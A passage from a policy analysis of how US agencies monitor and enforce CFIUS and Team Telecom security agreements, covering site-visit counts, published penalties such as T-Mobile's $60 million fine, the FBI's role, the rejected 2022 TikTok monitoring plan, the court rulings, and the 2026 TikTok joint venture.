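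One of the ten standards would fast-track repeat applicants that already have a mitigation agreement and are in "good standing". This would let Team Telecom concentrate on companies it doesn't know, and give companies with agreements a reason to comply with them. But the agencies' view of a company's standing depends on how closely they have checked it. They recommended revoking China Telecom's licences nearly 13 years after its 2007 letter, and for much of that time they had barely inspected the company. The fast track would work better if the agencies had to visit a company, or order an audit of it, before treating it as compliant.

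## Finding and punishing breaches of CFIUS agreements

The FCC could punish China Telecom by revoking its licence. CFIUS doesn't license businesses, so its main threats against a company that breaks a security agreement are to fine it or reopen a deal it thought was settled. CFIUS has rarely imposed fines, and it can't act on a breach until someone notices it.

### From a suspicion to a penalty

Suppose an agreement bars the foreign parent's engineers from an American company's customer records, and a third-party monitor finds one of their logins in the access log. The monitor reports it to the monitoring agency. The company will probably report it too, if only because the monitor already has. Anyone else with information, such as a former employee, can send a tip to a Treasury address set up to receive them.

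The agency then asks the company to explain. A November 2024 Treasury rule widened the range of information CFIUS can demand, including from people outside the deal, according to Fenwick's *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Oversight and Monitoring Remain Active* (2025). If the answers don't settle the matter, officials can visit the company to interview senior executives and staff, inspect records and systems, and check whether the physical and computer access controls work.

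If the officials find a breach, they usually start by getting the company to fix it. CFIUS can negotiate a formal remediation plan and fine the company if it breaks the plan. When a first breach is accidental, limited and harmless, the agencies may only send a letter, which can count against the company if it commits another breach. Some of CFIUS's examples of breaches that ended this way sound fairly serious. One company failed to keep protected information on a separate network, and another failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property.

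For a more serious breach, CFIUS sends a notice of penalty. According to Fenwick, the maximum fine since the 2024 rule is $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. CFIUS can also seek a court injunction, require the company to file its future deals with CFIUS for up to five years, or withdraw the deal's safe harbor and begin a new review. That review may lead to stricter conditions or a forced sale.

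CFIUS treats a company more leniently if it reports its own breach promptly and cooperates. This gives the company a good reason to admit an accident, but much less reason to admit a deliberate breach that nobody has noticed. For a deliberate breach, the chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If skipping a required control saves a company $8 million and CFIUS has a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $80 million for the company to expect to lose money. CFIUS has never announced a fine that large, though the company would also risk losing the whole deal.

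### Forty visits in 2025

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, compared with 79 in 2024 and 43 in 2023. At the 2025 rate, each agreement would be visited about once every six years on average. Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* lists 242 agreements and conditions at the end of 2024, so the average that year was about one visit every three years.

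Individual agreements differ widely from these averages. An agency might visit a company with sensitive personal data every year, and never visit one that has only promised to keep supplying a part to the Pentagon. If the agencies had picked 40 different agreements at random each year, about four in ten of all agreements would have gone five years without a visit. The true share could well be higher, because repeat visits to the riskiest companies leave fewer for the rest. CFIUS doesn't publish a breakdown by agreement. The count also leaves out the work of third-party monitors and auditors, who may be on site far more often than officials.

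The number of visits was unusually high in 2024. MLex (2026) calculated an average of 47 visits a year over five years, or 39 without 2024. Biden administration officials had promised more visits, and the staff of the Treasury's CFIUS programme grew from 88 full-time posts in fiscal year 2023 to 122 in fiscal year 2024. The six-week government shutdown in autumn 2025 may partly explain that year's drop, but at the 2024 pace those weeks would account for only about nine of the 39 lost visits. CFIUS also mentioned "considerable staffing shortages".

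The agencies were short of staff before the shutdown. According to WTTL's *CFIUS Volume Growth Calls for Reforms*, a summary of GAO's 2024 audit, officials at three of the five agencies examined said they had too few resources for monitoring and enforcement. Two agencies couldn't meet their own targets for site visits. GAO made five recommendations to improve the agencies' capacity for this work, and the Treasury agreed with them.

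CFIUS disclosed no fines for 2025. The law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the committee's enforcement that year as "less strident". The agencies did find breaches, and CFIUS says that many breaches don't lead to a penalty, but it doesn't say how many there were. Outsiders can't tell whether companies behaved better in 2025 or officials put less effort into finding breaches. Some cases from that year may still be under investigation, since the largest case so far took years to become public.

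### T-Mobile's $60 million penalty

T-Mobile is an American mobile phone company majority-owned by Germany's Deutsche Telekom. In 2018, it signed a security agreement with CFIUS over its merger with Sprint, a rival carrier. The agreement isn't public, but CFIUS has described two of its requirements in general terms. T-Mobile had to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data, and it had to report any such access promptly.

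CFIUS determined that T-Mobile failed in both duties between August 2020 and June 2021. The company blamed technical problems that arose as it combined its systems with Sprint's. Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024) quotes a company statement that the problems affected information from "a small number of law enforcement information requests". Sweeting's *T-Mobile Fined $60m Over Data Security Violations* reports that some of this data went to the wrong recipients.

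T-Mobile stressed that the data never left the law enforcement community. That makes the mistake less alarming, but a request for a customer's phone records can reveal whom investigators are watching. If the customer is a suspected spy, investigators will want very few people to know, even within law enforcement. CFIUS concluded that the breaches harmed national security but hasn't publicly explained how.

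Neither T-Mobile nor CFIUS has said publicly who first noticed the problem. T-Mobile said it had reported the matter "in a timely manner", while CFIUS said the company had failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the investigation. Both could be partly true if T-Mobile reported some incidents on time and others late. The committee probably learned of at least some of them from the company. Neither side mentioned a third-party monitor, and it isn't clear that the agreement required one.

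CFIUS sent T-Mobile its first notice of penalty in 2023, settled the case in 2024, and announced the fine that August, more than three years after the last incident. According to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024), the committee broke with past practice by naming the company. CFIUS can say more about a case when the company has already disclosed its agreement, as T-Mobile had.

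CFIUS's largest ever fine was therefore for an apparent accident at a company whose owner is from an allied country. In its account, CFIUS doesn't accuse Deutsche Telekom of seeking the data. The case suggests that agreements can eventually catch a careless company, but it reveals little about how well they would work against an owner that wanted the data and tried to hide its access.

### How the other breaches came to light

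CFIUS has published descriptions of nine penalties since 2018. One was a $1.25 million fine for a filing that contained forged documents and signatures, and the other eight were for breaches of agreements or orders. Apart from T-Mobile's, those breaches were:

| Fine | Breach | Published evidence of how CFIUS found out |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (2018) | The company did not set up required security policies or send adequate reports | None, but the government would have received the poor reports |
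| $750,000 (2019) | The company did not properly restrict and monitor access to protected data | None |
| $100,000 (2023) | The foreign owner missed a deadline to sell its stake | The company did not give timely warning |
| $200,000 (2023) | The foreign owner missed a deadline to sell its stake | The company did not give timely notice |
| $990,000 (2023) | The company twice failed to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website | The company did not report the breaches itself |
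| $8.5 million (2024) | The majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, leaving nobody to oversee security | None |
| $18 million (2024) | The parties did not move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed | None |

CFIUS does not say whether a third-party monitor found any of these breaches, and in most cases it gives no indication of who did. The published record therefore can't show whether third-party monitors are good at finding violations.

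Most of these breaches would have been hard to hide for long. An official can see that a report is missing, a deadline has passed or a board has lost its directors, and anyone could have checked the website. Only the 2019 case and T-Mobile's clearly involved people getting access to data, the main worry with a foreign-owned digital service. The agencies may find it easier to prove that a company has left a post vacant than that someone in another country has read a file.

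Colin Costello, a lawyer who represented the intelligence agencies on CFIUS from 2016 to 2020, told MLex that companies report most violations themselves. This can apply only to violations the government knows about, because nobody can count the breaches that companies successfully hide.

Self-reports may also hide some of the monitors' work. A monitor may find a suspicious login and tell the company's security officer, and the company may then report it as its own discovery. Or the company may report a problem because it knows the monitor would find it at the next review. CFIUS would probably record both as voluntary disclosures, even though the monitor contributed to them. CFIUS could clear this up without naming any company by publishing each year how many breaches it first heard about from companies, monitors, auditors and its own inspectors.

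The list of fines may be incomplete. For 2023, Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024) counts four, but CFIUS describes only three. For 2024, Mondaq counts five, but CFIUS describes only four. T-Mobile's case ran across both years, which might explain the difference for 2023 but not for 2024. Either count is still a big increase, because CFIUS had announced just two penalties in the nearly 50 years before 2023.

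### The FBI's limited role

The FBI "does not independently monitor compliance with CFIUS" agreements, according to a July 2024 declaration in the U.S. Supreme Court file by Kevin Vorndran, then head of its counterintelligence division. It has no agents or analysts assigned to look for breaches, including those that companies conceal, and gets involved only when one of the monitoring agencies asks.

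The bureau can help an agency by checking the backgrounds of people and suppliers, using public sources, criminal records and its own files. It can send specialists on a site visit, or brief officials on threats such as foreign hackers. When a deal affects law enforcement, it may also help draft the agreement.

If an agency finds a violation, the FBI can examine the evidence and may open an investigation, but the agency must first supply enough information to show grounds for one. This requirement is a problem when a foreign government secretly directs a breach. The FBI is much better equipped than a private monitor to find out what foreign intelligence officers are doing, but it may have no reason to look until the monitor or the company reports something. The FBI could investigate the same company for other reasons, though Vorndran said any such investigation of TikTok would be unrelated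 to monitoring an agreement.

American law also limits what the FBI can do. Vorndran noted that the law generally treats a Chinese company's American subsidiary as a US person, with strong legal and constitutional protections. The FBI has less freedom to investigate the subsidiary than China has to pressure the parent company.

Christopher Simkins, TikTok's expert, thought the government was exaggerating its shortage of staff. Outside firms would have done most of the monitoring under the draft TikTok agreement, so officials would mainly have had to read the findings and decide how to respond. He was right that the plan didn't depend on FBI agents, but private auditors couldn't have seen what Chinese officials were asking ByteDance to do.

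### The "kill switch" in the TikTok draft

Article XXI of the TikTok draft would have given the agencies a much harsher remedy than a fine, letting them tell Oracle to stop allowing downloads and updates of the app in the United States. TikTok called this a "kill switch". According to the Dayton Daily News, the company said CFIUS could have used it to suspend the platform if TikTok didn't comply with the agreement.

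Simkins wrote that the agencies alone would have decided whether a violation had occurred, and that a stop would have had to take effect within three days. If the companies hadn't complied, the agencies could have told Oracle to cut off users' access. He knew of no other CFIUS agreement that gave the government a unilateral remedy this large.

David Newman, the Justice Department official, considered the switch much weaker than its nickname suggested. The draft called it a "temporary stop" and allowed it only for specific listed violations. Most of these were easy to recognise, such as failing to pay Oracle, preventing it from inspecting code, or running code that nobody had reviewed. Others depended on a notice from Oracle, for instance that the companies had stored data without the required access controls. The agencies couldn't have stopped the app simply because American intelligence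 concluded that the risk was growing.

Simkins replied that the list did protect the algorithm and users' data because it included unreviewed code and access control failures. That is true, but neither item would clearly have covered manipulation through approved code or misuse of data that ByteDance was allowed to receive.

A longer list might not have made the government willing to use the switch. Shutting down TikTok would have punished its 170 million American users, including those who earned a living on it, for something ByteDance had done. Blocking only downloads and updates would have been milder, but people who already had the app would presumably have kept using it without security fixes. Officials would have wanted strong evidence before doing either, and Newman expected ByteDance to challenge them at every stage.

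Faced with ambiguous evidence, such as an odd pattern in the recommended videos, the agencies would probably have asked for an explanation and then a remediation plan. ByteDance could have predicted this, so the switch would have done little to deter small or deniable breaches. The government had already shown such restraint during negotiations with ByteDance, when it didn't enforce President Trump's August 2020 order to sell TikTok's American business.

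Newman objected, more basically, that officials would have had to discover a threat in time to stop it. Simkins pointed to the draft's one-day reporting rule but, as with the cable agreements, the day started only when someone learned of the violation. Newman also thought that Chinese agents would not fear American fines or prosecution, and that the US subsidiary's staff would not resist pressure from Beijing.

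He may have been right about the agents, but ByteDance had a valuable business to lose, so the switch could still have deterred the company or, if that failed, ended a breach. The government would have found smaller sanctions easier to use. The draft included fines, and it separately allowed Oracle to suspend part of the service over unsafe code. It could also have provided for a pause in any data transfer that ByteDance couldn't explain, which would have put pressure on the company without closing the app.

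### The 2025 move away from open-ended agreements

In February 2025, the Trump administration's America First Investment Policy criticised "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements. It said mitigation should generally consist of concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time. Selling a sensitive business unit would fit this description, but a promise to deny a foreign parent access to customer data for as long as it owns the company would not.

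CFIUS had already begun to rely less on agreements. It cleared 52 deals with mitigation in 2022 and only 15 in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It also began ending more agreements well before the new policy. MLex reports that it ended eight in 2021, 25 in 2024 and 23 in 2025.

The best argument for the policy is that monitoring takes time and some agreements no longer need it. Costello called these "Zombie" agreements because the original risk has faded or another law now deals with it. Companies also complain that the agreements are expensive to administer. If CFIUS ended 100 obsolete agreements and kept making 40 visits a year, it could visit each of the remaining 134 about every three years and four months, instead of every six years.

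A one-off action is also easier to check than a permanent one. The two companies that missed their deadlines to sell didn't warn CFIUS in time, but the agencies knew the date and could see that neither had sold. Newman, who served under Biden, similarly said it was particularly hard to trust a company when the industry was changing fast, the risks took many forms, and the measures would have to last forever.

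The policy is harder to apply when the risk lasts as long as the foreign ownership. T-Mobile's breaches began about two years after it signed its agreement, while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. An inspector who checked a list of completed tasks in 2018 could not have found them. A digital service changes its software and staff all the time, so a control that works when a deal closes may fail a year later.

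Refusing open-ended terms could also stop deals that would have gone ahead with them. Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024* (2025) argues that even onerous conditions can help a company if its deal would otherwise be prohibited. DLA Piper cautions that fewer agreements don't necessarily mean laxer review, because some risks are too hard to monitor and some companies may abandon a deal or never file it.

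The change may be smaller in practice than the policy suggests. In 2026, CFIUS still required mitigation measures to remain verifiable "for as long as needed". Costello expects the Trump administration to enforce agreements and punish violations much as the Biden administration did. The lack of fines for 2025 is some evidence against this, but it is too early to be sure, because a breach from late 2025 might not become public until 2028 or 2029 if CFIUS took as long over it as it did over T-Mobile's case.

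## Why the US government refused TikTok's monitoring plan and later approved a new arrangement

The Biden administration refused TikTok's draft agreement of August 2022, mainly because officials didn't think anyone could reliably check whether ByteDance was complying. The agreement would have lasted as long as ByteDance owned the app, and the Trump administration later criticised open-ended commitments of this kind. In January 2026, the Trump administration approved an arrangement that keeps several of the same safeguards but puts the app under different owners.

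### How the talks ended

CFIUS became involved because ByteDance had bought the app Musical.ly before relaunching TikTok in the United States in 2018. According to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in an *Appendix* (2024) to TikTok's Supreme Court filing, the committee concluded on 1 August 2020 that TikTok couldn't reduce the risk enough. President Trump ordered a sale two weeks later, and TikTok sued. In February 2021, the court paused the case so that the new Biden administration could look for an alternative.

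Over the next two years, the two sides exchanged scores of drafts. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls with the government in 2021 and 2022, and nine written presentations. A TikTok witness called the talks "productive", and the government called them "intensive".

TikTok later complained that the government had broken off the talks. But David Newman, a Justice Department official whose declaration is in the U.S. Supreme Court file, said officials were still sending ByteDance questions in January 2023 and told the companies on 6 March that the draft wasn't good enough. He said senior officials had found only one workable solution: selling TikTok's American operations to a trusted buyer and moving development of the source code and algorithm out of China.

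Meetings continued until at least September 2023, but the government would now support only a sale. So TikTok was right that negotiations over monitoring had ended, although the government was still willing to discuss how to separate the code from ByteDance.

### The government's objections

Newman's case began with Chinese law, which requires companies based in China to cooperate with requests from Chinese law enforcement and forbids them from disclosing that they have done so. If a third-party monitor had asked ByteDance whether an official had demanded American data, ByteDance could not lawfully have said yes.

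Newman also doubted that the US subsidiary would be independent, because ByteDance would have filled two of the five board seats at the subsidiary's parent, TikTok's American company. That board could not have reached a quorum without ByteDance or made certain decisions without its vote. He also expected informal pressure, often in person, which would leave little evidence for a monitor to find.

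Even a monitor with complete records might not have recognised a breach, because permitted and forbidden conduct could look the same, as with the heating tool and the approved data transfers. Newman gives the example of a foreign adversary invading an American ally. Videos criticising the alliance then spread on TikTok, either because Americans like them or because Beijing asked for them.

His objection about resources was less convincing. He wrote that checking compliance would take resources "far beyond" what the government and Oracle had, partly because the platform contained 2 billion lines of code. But ByteDance would have paid for most of the monitoring, and the agencies could have demanded a bigger budget or permitted fewer features. Even with more money, though, monitors wouldn't have known why an employee had promoted a video, so his objection about visibility would still have applied.

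Newman also said that CFIUS accepts agreements with other companies because it can usually address their risks with "bright-line" rules, such as a ban on certain people entering a building. TikTok would not accept an equivalent rule, such as a ban on collecting Americans' data. He added that officials expect some minor breaches under any agreement, but that they had never tried to control these risks in an app with so many American users.

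### Simkins's reply

Christopher Simkins, TikTok's expert, assumed for the sake of argument that China posed a high threat. He then asked how China could carry out that threat if the companies fully implemented the draft agreement. He thought the government had made an "analytic mistake" by treating the size of the threat as evidence that the safeguards would fail.

To manipulate TikTok, someone would have to alter the code, influence the recommendation engine's training or promote particular videos. Under the draft, people outside ByteDance's control would have overseen each of these. The engine would have had to run in Oracle's cloud, and the US subsidiary and Oracle would have audited it. A council of outside experts, all US citizens living in the country, would have reviewed the "playbook" for human moderators, and the government and Oracle would each have had a copy.

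Simkins concluded that Beijing would probably find it easier to influence other social networks in the United States. He also thought the government would have had more visibility into TikTok than into any other major network.

His case depended on the controls reinforcing each other. Suppose three checks each miss half of all violations. If they work independently, only one violation in eight gets past all three. But if they all rely on the same Oracle logs, any violation missing from the logs gets past all three. Several of the draft's overseers relied on Oracle for records or access, so adding more of them would have helped less than adding independent ones.

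Simkins also argued that Oracle, a long-standing government supplier, was unlikely to have promised controls it couldn't deliver. This is some evidence that Oracle could do the tasks in its contract, but not that those tasks would have stopped Chinese influence.

Outsiders cannot fully judge either man's case because the government redacted parts of Newman's declaration as classified. Simkins had to respond to the declaration without seeing those parts.

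### Does monitoring require trust?

According to Newman, an agreement needs "a baseline level of trust" to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. A company's staff handle its data and code every day, and officials can't watch each decision, so the company has to be willing to enforce the rules on itself. The Biden administration concluded that ByteDance could not be trusted to do this. The government blacked out the paragraphs that follow both statements, among others.

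Taken literally, Newman's claim that monitoring requires trust is odd. Governments ask for monitoring because they don't trust a company to keep its word, so requiring trust first would limit monitoring to the companies that need it least.

Newman's own examples suggest a narrower claim, that the government has to trust a company about whatever monitoring would miss. He imagined a Chinese company investing in a business near a sensitive military site. CFIUS could require fences, bar Chinese citizens from the premises, and have a trusted firm check everyone's identification at the entrance. Officials could then review the logbook and camera footage. They would need very little trust in the investor, because it would be hard for anyone to enter unseen. Newman thought that monitoring would miss a great deal at TikTok.

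Newman also judged a company's trustworthiness by its incentives. The Defense Department signs similar agreements with foreign-owned contractors only if it believes that business incentives alone motivate them to comply. These contractors want to keep their government contracts, so the threat of losing that business persuades them to comply. A company controlled by a hostile government might put that government's aims ahead of its own profits.

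Suppose ByteDance's American business was worth $40 billion, and secretly breaching the security agreement carried a 5% chance of being detected and losing that whole business. The expected loss would be $2 billion, enough to deter most breaches for commercial gain. Now suppose Beijing ordered the breach, and refusing carried a 10% chance of losing a Chinese business worth $200 billion. The expected loss from refusing would be $20 billion, so ByteDance would do better to obey unless the chance of detection was above 50%.

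The figures are invented, and they assume that Washington would actually impose the loss. But they show how a monitor could be good enough for an ordinary company but not for one that a foreign government can threaten. They also show that the detection rate matters as well as trust. If monitoring had caught 60% of breaches, ByteDance would have had a reason to refuse even under that pressure.

American agencies haven't always applied Newman's rule. In 2007, they accepted a letter of assurances from China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned company, and then barely inspected it for a decade. They either trusted the company too easily or thought they didn't need to trust it. The case can't show whether close monitoring works on a distrusted company, because the agencies didn't monitor China Telecom closely.

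Newman's reasons for distrusting ByteDance vary in strength. The tracking of journalists in 2022 was serious misconduct, and ByteDance admitted it. Newman also cited a children's privacy complaint that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had referred to the Justice Department. The complaint came despite a settlement in 2019. A broken promise to one American agency would be highly relevant to another, but a referral doesn't establish that ByteDance broke one. The commission also announced the referral in June 2024, so it can't explain a refusal in March 2023.

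In another example, from April 2018, ByteDance's founder responded to Chinese officials' complaints by promising to increase the number of censors from 6,000 to 10,000. This is good evidence that the company gave way to Beijing over content in China, but weaker evidence about what it could have done inside a system that Oracle ran.

A trial could have narrowed the disagreement. The draft already let the third-party monitor hire testers to attack the company's systems. Officials could have had testers send marked data to ByteDance, or promote chosen videos under a pretext, and counted how many attempts Oracle noticed. They would then have known more about how much they were being asked to take on trust. A trial couldn't have reproduced everything a real intelligence service might do, but it would have been better than relying on rival experts' predictions.

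### What the courts decided

TikTok argued that the 2024 law requiring a sale or a ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the government could have signed the draft agreement instead. Two courts therefore had to consider monitoring as an alternative to a sale.

The D.C. Circuit (2024) ruled against TikTok on 6 December. It assumed the law had to pass the strictest constitutional test, under which TikTok could win by identifying a less restrictive option that worked "equally or almost equally" well. Monitoring could not easily meet this standard, because it was being compared with complete separation from ByteDance. The judges had "no doubt" that the draft monitoring plan would have reduced the government's concerns to some extent, but they found that it did not meet the standard.

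TikTok said the two sides disagreed about facts, which would require further proceedings. The court called their disagreements matters of judgement. For example, both sides accepted that Oracle would review the code within 180 days, but they disagreed about whether the review would be good enough. The court treated the arguments about anonymised data, the US subsidiary's independence and the "kill switch" the same way. It wrote that the result would have been the same even if it had resolved every supposed factual dispute in TikTok's favour.

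The court said it could "neither fault nor second guess" the executive branch's lack of confidence in monitoring and in ByteDance's good faith. It compared the case with an earlier one about Chinese-controlled telecommunications companies, in which it had accepted that officials could not "reliably detect surreptitious, state-sponsored efforts at evasion".

Some of these questions were partly factual, such as how often Oracle's reviewers would miss a planted flaw. How many misses the country should tolerate is a matter of judgement, which courts have good reason to leave to officials responsible for security. The court treated the whole question as one of judgement, so it did not have to find out how well the monitoring would work.

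The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The D.C. Circuit said this might mean that China hadn't done so, or only that the government had a limited ability to monitor TikTok. The court also found it "striking" that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content anywhere at China's direction.

The court's one objection to monitoring that didn't depend on ByteDance's honesty was that it would raise free speech problems of its own. Under the draft agreement, American officials would have supervised the daily operations of a major communications platform and could have halted parts of it. This would have given the government some influence over the platform however well the monitoring worked, whereas a sale would leave the new owners free to show the same videos as before.

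Six weeks later, the Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) with no dissents. The justices applied a more lenient test, which doesn't require the government to choose the option that restricts speech least. They relied on the need to protect Americans' data and did not decide whether preventing covert manipulation could justify the law. They listed the draft agreement among the alternatives that they said did not alter their analysis.

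The Supreme Court noted the government's difficulty in monitoring data sharing, but it didn't examine whether Oracle could have overcome it. It wrote that the law's validity didn't depend on whether the justices agreed that the government had chosen the best approach. Justice Gorsuch came closer to endorsing the refusal. He thought the decision to reject the alternatives was "well founded" from what he could glean from the record, though he pointed out that the court had had only two weeks to resolve the case.

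The rulings are therefore weak evidence of how well the monitoring would have worked. The courts decided that Congress and the President could reject the monitoring plan, and the 2024 law left the President to decide whether any later sale was good enough.

### A year without enforcement

The law took effect on 19 January 2025, with ByteDance still in full control of TikTok. It allowed the President one extension of up to 90 days if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. President Trump, who took office on 20 January, instead delayed enforcement five times between January and September. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing against the eventual deal, alleges that he never made the required certifications.

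The administration also reassured the companies that kept TikTok running. The Department of Justice wrote to Apple that the company had "committed no violation" and that the government was irrevocably giving up any claims against it. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) criticised the reasoning in such letters as a radical theory of presidential power.

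For most of 2025, TikTok operated without a new owner or a signed security agreement. The government had told the courts that the risk was too serious even with Oracle, auditors and a government power to stop downloads, so it is hard to see why the same app would be less dangerous without most of those controls. The government could still reasonably have tolerated a few months of risk while it arranged a sale, as it had during the talks of 2021 and 2022.

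### What the joint venture changed

On 25 September 2025, Trump signed an order finding that a planned joint venture would be a "qualified divestiture" under the law. Such a sale must end a foreign adversary's control of the app and rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former Chinese affiliates, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

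The approved plan still included close monitoring of the software, algorithms and data flows, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee. The Attorney General would represent the government under the framework agreement. The summary doesn't identify the monitors or specify what the Attorney General could require them to do.

The deal that closed in January 2026 differs from the 2022 plan mainly in these ways:

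| | Draft agreement of August 2022 | Joint venture of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | ByteDance would have kept full ownership of the US subsidiary through TikTok's American company | ByteDance holds 19.9%; Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX hold 15% each; other investors hold the rest |
| Board | Three directors with no ties to ByteDance | Seven directors, most of them American; one is Shou Zi Chew, TikTok's global chief executive |
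| Algorithm | ByteDance would have developed the code; the US subsidiary would have trained the engine in Oracle's cloud | ByteDance owns the algorithm and licenses it; the venture retrains, tests and updates it on American data |
| Commercial business | ByteDance and TikTok could have received specified data for shopping and business purposes | ByteDance's American subsidiaries run shopping, advertising and marketing |
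| Government powers | The agencies could have inspected premises, rejected overseers and ordered a temporary stop | The government has not published the detailed terms |

The change in ownership is large, but some other changes give ByteDance more than the draft did. Chew's ties to ByteDance would have kept him off the board of the 2022 subsidiary, yet he sits on the new venture's board. With one vote of seven, he can't direct the venture, but he can take part in decisions about its budget and senior staff.

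The licence might not break the ban on cooperation over the algorithm if ByteDance handed over a copy once and the venture now develops it alone, because that could leave the two companies little to cooperate on. If ByteDance supplies regular updates, it is much harder to say that they have no operational relationship. ByteDance's role in connecting the American app with the global one raises the same problem, since Americans can't share videos with users elsewhere, or watch theirs, unless data keeps moving between the two apps.

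A former ByteDance employee and two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors are challenging the deal in the D.C. Circuit. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, they allege that the venture has too few engineers and relies on ByteDance staff to maintain the app. They say its data scientists work with ByteDance employees, including some in China, to write searches of American users' data, and often send the results back to them for testing and debugging. No court has tested these claims, and many apparently come from the former employee, who has a financial interest in the case.

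Some of their evidence comes from app store listings, which are easier to check. In March 2026, Apple's and Google's stores listed a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app. In Apple's store, the app had the same identification number as in Russia, Iraq and several other countries. This suggests that the venture didn't launch a separate app. It doesn't show who controls Americans' data or recommendations, because the servers behind an app can differ from country to country.

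The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the challengers filed too late and lack the kind of injury required to sue. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the court referred that request in July to the judges who will hear the full case. By mid-November, they had not ruled on whether the deal was lawful.

### TikTok returns to government phones

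A separate 2022 law had banned federal government devices from carrying TikTok or any successor app that ByteDance, or a company it owned, had developed or provided. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), dated 16 July, concluded that the ban no longer applied. The office, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, had told the White House much the same in February and March.

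T. Elliot Gaiser, who signed the opinion, argued that Congress had meant to ban the version of TikTok that could expose government data to ByteDance, not every app with that name. He reasoned that ByteDance no longer counts as the developer because the joint venture now provides the app and is retraining the algorithm. That conclusion is doubtful, because retraining changes what a model has learned but doesn't replace the code that ByteDance's engineers wrote. The opinion also doesn't discuss the licence.

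Gaiser then argued that a company with 19.9% of the venture didn't own it, because he read "owned" to mean holding a controlling stake. He wrote that people don't normally say every shareholder owns Meta, and that the 2024 law treats a company as free of foreign adversary control if the foreign stake is below 20%. He added that Congress had no reason to worry about a minority shareholder, because it couldn't overturn the majority's data protection policies.

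The reading is plausible as company law, but Congress put an explicit exception for divestitures in the 2024 law and none in the device ban. Gaiser acknowledged that this difference could support either reading. He also cited a court ruling that a reasonable person could think a company's largest shareholder owns or controls it, and ByteDance holds a larger stake than any of the three managing investors. He answered that those three together hold 45% and control the venture. He described that control as wholly American, although the United Arab Emirates' sovereign wealth fund backs one of the three, MGX.

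The Office of Legal Counsel relied on a 6 March letter from the venture's own general counsel for its facts about security. According to the letter, ByteDance's outside systems and staff are not allowed to "directly" access or retrieve data from the secure American environment. That could be true even if the former employee is right, because the venture's staff could run a search for ByteDance and send it the results. The opinion cites no government inspection, audit or report from Oracle. Gaiser accepted that his reading could be open to question if the facts turned out to be different.

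In 2023, officials wouldn't approve a plan that relied on ByteDance's good faith, even with inspectors, but in 2026 the government's lawyers accepted a company's own account of its safeguards. However, the venture isn't ByteDance, and lawyers answering a question about a statute often take their facts from others. Security officials may also have checked the venture separately without publishing the results.

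On 10 August, the White House budget director lifted the ban on using TikTok on government devices (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*), though under the legal opinion, each agency could still forbid it.

Critics thought the lawyers had stretched the statute. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* argues that the app is plainly a successor to the old one, because users never had to download a new version. EPIC's *TikTok can be on government phones. Managing it comes next* (2026) quotes Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the privacy group, who saw "very little benefit for very high risk".

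### New owners or a new standard?

One explanation for the government's change of mind is that the sale fixed what was wrong with the 2022 plan. Newman had worried mainly about the people who control data and code from day to day. Under the draft, they would have worked for a company that ByteDance owned. They now work for a venture whose main investors would lose money in a spying scandal, and their jobs don't depend on ByteDance. Beijing can still press ByteDance for American data, but ByteDance would have to get it from the venture. The Biden administration had also been asking for a sale since March 2023, so approving one wasn't in itself a retreat.

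But Biden's officials had also wanted the code and algorithm to be developed outside China. In May 2024, TikTok told the D.C. Circuit that new engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it. The joint venture began 20 months later. Either it built a capable team unusually fast, or TikTok had exaggerated the difficulty, or ByteDance's engineers are still doing much of the work. In the last case, the government would still need someone to inspect ByteDance's code, as it did in 2022.

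The other explanation is that the government lowered its standard for political reasons. The long period without enforcement is the best public evidence for this, because it began before any change in ownership. The challengers also allege that the administration turned down a $20 billion bid from a group that planned to comply fully with the law, and favoured buyers who paid $14 billion and had financial ties to the President. If this is true, officials had aims besides security, but the deal they chose could still be safe.

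On the public evidence, a combination of the two explanations seems more likely than either alone. American investors probably made the monitoring more trustworthy, while the administration accepted a continuing link with ByteDance that its predecessor would have refused.

The venture's records of code changes would help settle the question, because they should show who wrote each change since January 2026 and which company employed them. If the venture's own engineers wrote nearly all of the changes, the sale achieved most of what officials had demanded in 2023. If engineers in China wrote most of them, the government dropped one of its main conditions. The licence would show whether ByteDance has to keep supplying updates, and a list of the data sent to ByteDance would show whether the exceptions are narrower than those in the 2022 draft.

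It would also help to know what security officials thought before Trump signed the September 2025 order. An assessment from that time explaining how the new structure met each of Newman's objections would be good evidence that security drove the decision. If officials wrote their first assessment after the order, or advised against the deal, the political explanation would look much stronger. The absence of a scandal since January 2026 can't settle the matter, because Newman's main point was that a breach would be hard to detect.

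The lawsuit might make some of this public. The D.C. Circuit gave the government until 20 October 2026 to file a certified index of the record, which would list the documents behind the decision. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse showed no such filing by mid-November.

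## What changes when a monitor serves two rival governments

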